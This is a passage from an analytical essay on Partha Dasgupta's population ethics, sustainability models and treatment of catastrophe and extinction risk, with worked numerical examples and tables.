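This gives the couple a definite but odd answer. If equal sharing were impossible, they would have the child, since 41 is greater than 40. If equal sharing is possible, they don't have the child, even though they never adopt that arrangement.

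The best population also depends on how many people are already alive. In the invented economy, with a weight of 0.25, a living population of 1 billion should grow to 3.5 billion. A living population of 2 billion should stay at 2 billion, because each newcomer would make more existing people worse off, and their losses count at full weight. Dasgupta accepts such dependence as essential to the theory, and had argued in 1988 that no overall ethical ordering should be expected when numbers vary. His "optimum population" is therefore always relative to a starting population, and an outsider cannot use it to judge which of two histories is better.

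### Critical levels

Critical-level utilitarianism favours smaller populations while keeping a single ranking. It subtracts a fixed positive amount, the critical level, from each person's well-being before adding, so a new life improves the world only if its well-being exceeds that level. In the invented economy, a critical level of 0.3 gives a best population of 3.5 billion, the same as a weight of 0.25 with a starting population of 1 billion.

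Dasgupta thinks the critical-level view has "intractable problems", and one of them follows from his account of zero, on which a life with well-being of 0.2 is good for the person living it. A bar of 0.3 implies that adding this life makes the world worse even if nobody else is worse off, whereas generation-relative utilitarianism counts it as a small gain. Other critics object that, on the critical-level view, adding a miserable person can be better than adding people with good lives, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. For example, adding ten people at 0.2 lowers the critical-level total by 1, while adding one person at −0.5 lowers it by only 0.8. Subramanian argues in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics* that the Sadistic Conclusion is a less serious threat than it appears.

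Maskin finds Dasgupta's logic about zero "unassailable" but defends a bar above zero in one narrow case. A parent choosing how many children to have wants their lives to be really good, and might choose not to have a child whose life would be merely above zero. That seems true of many parents, but it describes what they hope for, and Dasgupta can accept it without agreeing that a modestly good life makes the world worse.

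Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, showed that many theories thought to escape the Repugnant Conclusion do so only because the usual definitions leave out cases in which some people are unaffected by the choice. Dasgupta's generation-relative utilitarianism is vulnerable to such a case. If the living neither gain nor lose, it ranks a thousand newcomers with well-being of 0.01 each above ten with 0.9 each, because their well-being sums to 10 instead of 9 and μ multiplies both sums equally. The theory limits population only when newcomers take something from people who already exist. This needn't trouble Dasgupta, who never thought that implying the conclusion refutes a theory, and Spears and Budolfson argue that escaping it shouldn't be a core goal of population ethics.

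### Demand and regeneration

In practice newcomers do take something, because they draw on a finite biosphere. The 2021 Review expresses the problem as an inequality:

N × y / α > G(S).

The left side is the yearly demand on nature, where N is the number of people, y is output per head, and α is the output people get from each unit of nature they use up or spoil. The right side, G, is the amount nature regenerates in a year, which depends on the remaining stock S. While demand exceeds regeneration, the stock shrinks, and a badly depleted stock regenerates less, which widens the gap.

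The Review put demand at 1.6 times regeneration, or "1.6 Earths". Closing that gap through efficiency (α) alone would take a 60% improvement if output did not grow. If output grew by 3% a year for fifty years, α would have to rise about sevenfold.

The figure comes from the Global Footprint Network, a research group that estimates the area of land and water needed to supply what people consume and absorb their waste. Dasgupta and S.J. Beard, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, use the group's slightly higher figure of 1.7 in a paper that Roussos and Bowman (2021) included in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*. Dasgupta and Beard admit they are nervous about relying on a single group, and they trust the finding that demand exceeds one Earth more than the exact number.

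They also assume that environmental impact grows roughly in proportion to the economy, but their own evidence doesn't fit this well. They report that the footprint was last close to one Earth in 1970, when the economy was 15% of its present size. Since then, output has grown nearly sevenfold while the footprint has grown by about 70%. Output per unit of footprint has therefore risen roughly fourfold, but this hasn't prevented the overshoot.

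### From 0.5 to 5 billion

Dasgupta has published several estimates of how many people the Earth should hold. In a paper with his daughter Aisha, a demographer, he divided world output of about $110 trillion by 1.6 to get a sustainable output of roughly $70 trillion. That would support 3.5 billion people at $20,000 each, or 7 billion at $10,000. They chose $20,000 because surveys in rich countries find little link between income and reported happiness above that level.

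*Time and the Generations* addresses population ethics. Cafaro, a philosopher who thinks the world is overpopulated, reports in *What is the optimal human population?* that its plausible assumptions yield optimum populations between 0.5 and 5 billion. Cafaro also reports that a later paper, which measured impact by production instead of consumption, estimated the optimum at 1.8 billion. Cafaro attributes the range to uncertainty about the biosphere's capacity, how much weight to give future people's well-being, and how to balance numbers against living standards.

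Dasgupta's paper with Beard lets readers see how much each assumption matters. It treats nature and produced capital as one stock, K, and assumes that output is proportional to the square root of the number of workers, who are half the population. Dasgupta and Beard calculate K's productivity from world output of $116 trillion and a population of 7.6 billion, then divide it by 1.5, a rounded-down footprint, to make it sustainable. With c₀ at $1,500 a year, they find that the Earth could hold 320 billion people at zero well-being.

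To find the optimum they suppose that each generation replaces itself. The best living standard is then

c = c₀ × [1 + (η−1)(1+μ)/(2μ)]^(1/(η−1)),

and the best population is 320 billion divided by (c/c₀)². With η at 2 and μ at 0.05, c is 11.5 times c₀, which gives 2.4 billion people on $17,250 each. Total utilitarianism would recommend 80 billion on $3,000. The other rows of this table apply the same formulas to different values.

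| μ | η | c₀ | Living standard | Best population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (total utilitarianism) | 2 | $1,500 | $3,000 | 80 billion |
| 0.1 | 2 | $1,500 | $9,750 | 7.6 billion |
| 0.05 (Dasgupta and Beard) | 2 | $1,500 | $17,250 | 2.4 billion |
| 0.02 | 2 | $1,500 | $39,750 | 0.5 billion |
| 0.05 | 3 | $1,500 | $7,000 | 14.5 billion |
| 0.05 | 2 | $3,000 | $34,500 | 0.6 billion |

Dasgupta and Beard call their choice of μ "a lunge in the dark". They infer only that it is well below 1, because Western parents spend a lot on the children they have but seem to feel little regret about those they chose not to have. Doubling their guess to 0.1 raises the optimum to 7.6 billion, the actual population when they wrote. In this model, the whole range from 0.5 to 5 billion corresponds to values of μ between about 0.02 and 0.08.

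The result is just as sensitive to η. Dasgupta thought a value of 3 reasonable in the climate debate, and here it raises the optimum to 14.5 billion people. They would produce about $100 trillion, more than the $77 trillion that a footprint of 1.5 allows, but even with output capped at $77 trillion the optimum would be 11 billion. The cap also rules out the 80 billion, who would produce $240 trillion. The claim that there are too many people therefore depends on both a low μ and a moderate η, but the claim that present consumption is unsustainable depends on neither.

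Maskin also doubts the value of η that Dasgupta and Beard use, because they take it from how people behave under risk, while their model contains no risk. A person's caution about gambles need not measure how much good consumption does her. He also does not think inequality aversion belongs in one person's well-being function, since it concerns how to combine the well-being of several people. Dasgupta can answer that a second meal does less good than a first even without risk. This is a good reason to think that well-being rises more slowly as consumption grows, but it does not determine η, and the optimum depends heavily on η.

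### Would fewer people help?

In the inequality, a smaller population directly reduces the demand on nature. Greaves (2017) argues in *Climate change and optimum population* that the connection is less simple for climate change. Peak warming depends almost entirely on the total carbon people ever emit, however fast they do so. If half as many people took twice as long to burn the same fossil fuel, the peak would be just as high. Greaves calls this "population spreading", and it undermines the argument that fewer people means less warming.

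She still concludes that a smaller population would probably help, because it might reduce even the cumulative total and because slower warming would leave more time to adapt. Dasgupta's separate answer is that a fishery or a forest regenerates, so the rate of use matters in a way it doesn't for carbon. Half as many people taking half as much fish each year may let a stock recover that would otherwise collapse. He has long complained that the focus on climate change draws attention away from the rest of the biosphere.

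His model also has trouble explaining family size. If households held the values it assumes, richer ones would have larger families, but poorer families have more children on average. Dasgupta and Beard look for part of the explanation in common land. Where each household has a fixed share of the local woods and pasture, it bears the cost of another child itself, and the families' separate choices together produce the optimum. Where larger households get a larger share, as kinship groups in parts of sub-Saharan Africa have arranged, part of the cost falls on the neighbours and everyone has more children. Such land matters to the poor, and one study of Zimbabwean villages found that it supplied 35% of household income.

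Harcourt, who studies gender and development, thinks this method hides political judgements inside mathematics. The optimum is for the world as a whole, with no division into countries, and she argues that policies based on such reasoning tend to focus on African women's fertility while ignoring the mining, logging and agribusiness that create scarcity. She wants to start from reproductive justice, which combines a woman's freedom to decide about having children with the social and environmental conditions she needs to raise them.

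The inequality supports part of her case. Demand is N times y, so a person living on $1,500 a year adds about a tenth as much to it as one living on $15,000, if both use nature equally efficiently. Preventing births among the poorest would therefore do little to close the gap. Dasgupta says he only wanted a sense of the numbers, and he and Beard reject coercion. He and Aisha Dasgupta also give a reason for family planning that doesn't depend on the optimum. They argue that a poor, anaemic woman whose circumstances compel her to have sex and bear children needs contraception for her own sake, even if she tells a survey that she wants a large family. They go further and say that reproductive rights should not always override the interests of people who suffer environmental harm from additional births. That conclusion does rely on the model, and a global average can't show which births cause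 the harm.

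## Catastrophe, human extinction and the ranking of risks

Dasgupta's saving test assumes that people know how productive their capital will be. Later in the same 2008 paper, he made the return on capital uncertain and found that, if the return varies enough, his sum of well-being can no longer be used to guide decisions.

He kept the economy in which wealth earns 4% a year on average and δ is 0.1%, but let the return vary at random from year to year. A high η is still a reason to save less, but it is now also a reason to save more, in case later generations turn out to be poor. The best share of output to save is roughly

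s ≈ (r − δ)/(ηr) + (η − 1)σ²/(2r),

where r is now the average return and σ (sigma) is its standard deviation, which measures how widely it varies. The second term is the precaution against bad luck. With η at 3, his exact formula gives:

| σ | Best share of output to save |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32% |
| 4% | 36% |
| 8% | 48% |
| 12% | 69% |
| 16% | 98% |

(Dasgupta prints 38% instead of 36%.) When η is 1, the precautionary term disappears, so risk has no effect on saving. He considered this another argument against that value.

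In this economy, raising η from 1 to 3 increases saving only if σ is above about 16.0%. With η at 3, the best saving share reaches 100% when σ is about 16.3% (Dasgupta gives 17%), and above that limit no best policy exists. With η at 2, the limit is about 20%. Dasgupta called uncertainty of this size large, "but perhaps not remarkably so".

Suppose that in a hypothetical economy η is 2, so that the harm of low consumption is proportional to 1/C, and that each year wealth is equally likely to grow by 60% or shrink by 40%. Wealth grows by 10% a year on average. But the average of 1/1.6 and 1/0.6 is 1.146, so expected harm grows by 14.6% a year even if everything is saved, and faster if less is saved, because runs of bad years do more damage than runs of good years can offset. A δ of 0.1% barely slows this growth. The sum is therefore minus infinity at every saving rate, including 100%, at which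 nobody ever consumes anything.

### Thin tails and fat tails

Dasgupta's returns have thin tails, so the probability of an extreme outcome falls very quickly as the outcome gets worse. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman had reached a similar breakdown with fat tails, where the probability falls slowly. Weitzman (2009) explained in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that there is too little evidence to pin down how bad a catastrophe could be. Allowing for the chance that the world is more variable than past records suggest makes the tail fatter. He concluded that this uncertainty can easily matter more than the discount rate.

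Nordhaus (2010) set out the conditions for Weitzman's Dismal Theorem. With fat tails and strong aversion to risk, expected well-being, or the expected value of an extra unit of consumption, may not exist. In that case, the usual cost-benefit analysis can't be done.

In Weitzman's case, the expectation is infinite even for a single future date. In Dasgupta's, the expected harm at any one date is finite, but the calculation breaks down when that harm is added up over an endless future. The calculation can therefore break down without fat tails. Dasgupta agreed that nobody knows the true probabilities a century or two ahead, and described his thin-tailed model as working "with one hand tied behind our back".

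### Four ways out

Setting η close to 1 would restore an answer, but Dasgupta dismissed this as a technical fix because of what that value implies for saving. He considered four other solutions and found none fully satisfactory.

One response to the infinite sum is to rule out the worst outcomes, as large climate models do by considering a limited set of scenarios. Dasgupta objected that there is no recipe for deciding where to set the cutoff. The cutoff may also have to be severe. In the invented economy, wealth never falls by more than 40% in a year, and the sum is still infinite. To make it finite without changing the good years, the evaluator has to assume that wealth never falls by more than about 27% in a year.

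He also considered ending the calculation at a fixed date, but any date would be arbitrary, and the choice would greatly affect the result. In the invented economy, expected harm is several hundred times greater in year 100 than in year 50, so the last few years before the cutoff largely determine the result.

The evaluator could instead assume that the yearly chance of extinction keeps rising, but Dasgupta saw no scientifically reasonable way to describe such a rise. In the hypothetical economy, the chance would have to climb above about 13% a year, so the evaluator would get a usable answer only by assuming that humanity would almost certainly die out soon afterwards.

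The last option is to put a floor under well-being, so that no amount of poverty counts as an infinite loss. Economists have little experience with such functions, Dasgupta said, but this looks like the best of the four options. A person who consumes nothing dies, and a death is terrible but not infinitely bad. A floor also fits his suggestion that η should rise with consumption, and it makes the sum finite for any constant δ above zero. But this approach leaves open how low the floor should be, and the amount worth spending on protection depends on that. In an annex to the biodiversity review for HM Treasury, he returned to the problem and linked fat tails to the St Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a gamble with an infinite expected payoff.

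### Spending more without a proof

Dasgupta worried about the climate more because of earth science than because of his formula. The planet's systems have tipping points, thresholds beyond which they move into a different state and may not return. Atmospheric carbon dioxide was at 385 parts per million when he wrote, higher than at any time in at least 650,000 years. He argued that measurements from the recent past are a poor guide to a world at 560 parts per million or more. Nobody has data on what happens beyond the thresholds, and because the changes are irreversible, data gathered after crossing one might come too late to help.

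Dasgupta concluded that a person may reasonably think humanity should spend "a lot more" on climate change than the 2% of rich countries' GDP he said Stern had proposed, even if no formal model can justify it. The no-optimum result alone doesn't support this conclusion, because a sum that can't rank policies can't show that higher spending is better. Tipping points support it better, because cutting emissions could make bad luck less likely, whereas people in Dasgupta's model can only save more to cushion themselves against it. That is a good reason to act before anyone can calculate the ideal amount to spend, but it doesn't establish a limit on spending.

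### Extinction and responsibility

When Dasgupta treats δ as a yearly hazard of extinction, he assumes that no policy can change it. Adding a constant to everyone's well-being then doesn't change which policy is best. But if a policy can change humanity's chance of surviving, the evaluator has to know how good it is that people exist at all, so the zero line of population ethics matters again.

In a passage from *On Natural Capital* excerpted by Literary Hub, Dasgupta distinguishes risks that humanity creates from those it can't control, such as the kind of event behind the mass extinction 66 million years ago. He thinks extinction from natural causes is inevitable and nobody's fault. But people are responsible for a risk that would disappear if they behaved differently, so he gives it greater "moral gravity". He believes that climate change and the loss of species both raise the risk of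 human extinction, and that emitting even a billion tons of carbon adds to it slightly.

This contrast leaves out natural dangers that people could prevent. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth and engineers could deflect it, letting it hit would be a choice, even though nobody caused the danger. Dasgupta's own test is whether changing our behaviour would avoid the risk, and by that test we would be responsible for this risk too. Having caused a danger may create an extra duty, as he argued in saying that rich countries owe something to the victims of warming, but it doesn't make the resulting extinction any worse. If two extinctions were equally likely and equally preventable, ranking the human-made one first would require some principle beyond the sum of well-being.

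### What the living would lose

Dasgupta titled one section of the biodiversity review "The Repugnance of Existential Risks". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A total utilitarian measures the loss from extinction as the well-being of everyone who would otherwise have lived. Dasgupta finds something "cold and impersonal" in this measure and looks for a more personal reason to care about extinction.

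Dasgupta takes this idea from the American writer Jonathan Schell. According to The New York Review of Books, Schell argued in 1982 that nuclear war might destroy the ozone layer and make human life impossible. Schell also thought that knowing nobody would come after them would devalue the lives of people now alive. He gave the example of an artist, whose work loses much of its point if there will be no one to see it.

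Most people don't make lasting art, so Dasgupta extends the argument to families. Parents pass on values, stories and rituals, and want their children to pass them on in turn. He calls children a means of "living through time, not merely in time". Future people therefore do something for us, which he thinks Kant and the Russian writer Alexander Herzen missed when they complained that earlier generations toil for later ones and get nothing back. Extending the argument to families also fills a gap in the argument from art. If nobody wanted children for their own sake, everyone might leave it to others to raise the artist's future audience. A private wish to hand on a family's way of life gives people a reason to raise children themselves.

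Dasgupta concludes from this that each generation is a trustee, receiving cultural, produced and natural assets from the previous generation on the understanding that it will pass them on, with suitable changes. He had reached the same idea from generation-relative utilitarianism in his essay *Birth and Death*. Trusteeship adds a backward-looking reason to avoid extinction, because a generation that let humanity end would break the understanding on which it received those assets.

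The loss to the living may not account for everything that is bad about extinction. If humanity died painlessly and without warning tonight, nobody would live through the loss of meaning that Schell described. Dasgupta could reply that the artist's project would still have failed, even if she never found out. But that doesn't explain why it should matter whether humanity would otherwise have lasted a thousand years or a million. A few more centuries would give most projects an audience, yet far more lives would be lost in the second case.

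In the passage Dasgupta quotes, Schell called the cancellation of all future generations a "separate, distinct loss" from the deaths of the living, and in a sense a larger one. Dasgupta says his own perspective is compatible with counting well-being across the generations. His argument is most useful as a supplement to such counting, because it gives even someone who places no weight on potential people a reason to care whether humanity continues.

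### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Dasgupta's practical connection with these questions was through the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. *Professor Sir Partha Dasgupta*, the Centre for Science and Policy's profile of him on a university website, calls him a co-founder of CSER. But *Existential Risk*, a University of Cambridge submission to Britain's national research assessment, lists the founders in 2012 as the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. That submission, Dasgupta's CV and a 2019 CSER report all call him the centre's chair.

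Dasgupta co-organised a workshop at the Vatican in May 2014 and afterwards urged the Pope to speak about climate change. The university says the resulting Vatican report partly informed the 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'*. Universities write these submissions to show their influence, so they are not neutral, but the claim here is modest.

When the Centre posted its 2019 report on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people compare ways of doing good, a reader asked what Dasgupta's new review of biodiversity had to do with existential risk. A staff member replied that the loss of species and sudden changes in ecosystems contribute to it. A critic disagreed, writing that humans had wiped out about 1% of species and that ecosystems usually deteriorate gradually, which gives people time to respond. He added that the benefits of nature depend mostly on local conditions, and that Polynesian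 settlers had destroyed many of Hawaii's species with almost no effect on ecosystems elsewhere.

The Centre's co-director conceded much of this. He said the Centre had no official position, and that he knew of nobody there who thought biodiversity loss posed a direct risk of human extinction. He thought it could still make other disasters more dangerous, and cited an estimate that it might cost 7% of world GDP a year. The critic called that figure highly uncertain and worried that someone as influential as Dasgupta would distract ministers from larger risks. The co-director replied that ministers don't have a fixed amount of attention, and that respected work on nature could make them more willing to hear about other dangers.

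Dasgupta's claim in *On Natural Capital* that the loss of species adds to the risk of extinction is therefore firmer than his co-director's view in 2019. The Hawaiian example is weak evidence against it, because settlers on one island could rely on ecosystems elsewhere and humanity as a whole can't. But a global ecological collapse wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. Luke Kemp, another of the Centre's researchers, later took up this question in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, and also argued that existing definitions of "existential" are of little use for assessing the danger.

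### Which risks should come first?

Longtermists hold that improving the far future should be among our main moral priorities, and many put preventing extinction first. One can use Dasgupta's framework to test that ranking. Suppose well-being is the same every year, and a policy could remove an extra one-percentage-point risk of extinction this year. If the risk in each later year is a constant 0.1%, humanity can expect about 1,000 more years, so the policy is worth 1% of that, or 10 years of everyone's well-being.

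For comparison, the Australian Treasury (2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction over the next century, or about 0.18% a year.

| Assumption | Value of removing one point of risk |
|---|---|
| Hazard of 0.1% a year | 10 years |
| Hazard of 0.18% a year | 5.5 years |
| Hazard of 1% a year | 1 year |
| Hazard of 0.1%, plus 2% a year for impatience | about half a year |
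| Hazard of 0.1%, weight of 0.25 on potential people | about 2.5 years |

A higher lasting hazard makes survival this year less valuable, because humanity is more likely to die out soon anyway. A policy that removes a tenth of the year's ordinary hazard is therefore worth a tenth of a year however dangerous the world is, because the hazard cancels out. Someone who thinks the danger is high needs a further reason to give extinction overwhelming priority, such as a belief that the danger will pass. If the hazard is 1% a year for fifty years and 0.01% a year afterwards, removing one percentage point of risk now is worth about 60 years.

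The last row needs a correction, since people already alive count at full weight. If they have 40 years left on average, the value rises from 2.5 to about 2.8 years. With the weight of 0.05 that Dasgupta and Beard used in their population model, the value is about 0.9 years, nearly half of it from people now alive. Dasgupta introduced the weight for decisions about having children, so applying it to extinction goes beyond that use.

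If the weight does apply, it lowers the value of preventing extinction relative to preventing lasting damage. Suppose another policy would prevent a permanent 1% fall in well-being. At a hazard of 0.1%, that is also worth 10 years. The people it helps will exist whichever policy the evaluator chooses, so they count in full and its value stays at 10 years, while the value of preventing extinction falls to 2.8 years. (This assumes later generations are the same people either way, although large policies also change who is born.) Dasgupta's ethics can therefore rank preventing a lasting decline in nature above preventing a small risk of extinction, even when a total utilitarian would rank them equally.

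The case for ranking extinction far above other catastrophes may also fail without any change in ethics. A common longtermist argument is that killing everyone is far worse than killing 99% of people, because survivors could rebuild. According to *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, a summary of work by Alexandrie and Eden, the argument depends on the population eventually returning to the level it would have reached anyway. If it doesn't, a catastrophe that leaves survivors also prevents a huge number of future lives. In Dasgupta's account of nature, badly depleted ecosystems regenerate more slowly, which is one reason to doubt a full recovery.

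All these figures also assume that future lives are good. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even someone sure that survival is good needs to know how good it is before ranking it against other priorities. If future well-being were half the present level, the first value in the table would fall from 10 years to about 5.

Artificial intelligence was among the Centre's main subjects, but the University of Cambridge credits other people with that research and Dasgupta with work on climate and the environment. His argument about responsibility would apply to dangerous AI, because people would have built it and could have chosen not to. A percentage point of extinction risk counts the same in the calculation whether it comes from AI, a pandemic or an asteroid, so the ranking depends on how much risk each pound spent would remove.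 In a world of 8 billion people, one percentage point of risk this year means 80 million expected deaths, which is a strong reason to reduce it even for someone who gives potential people no weight.
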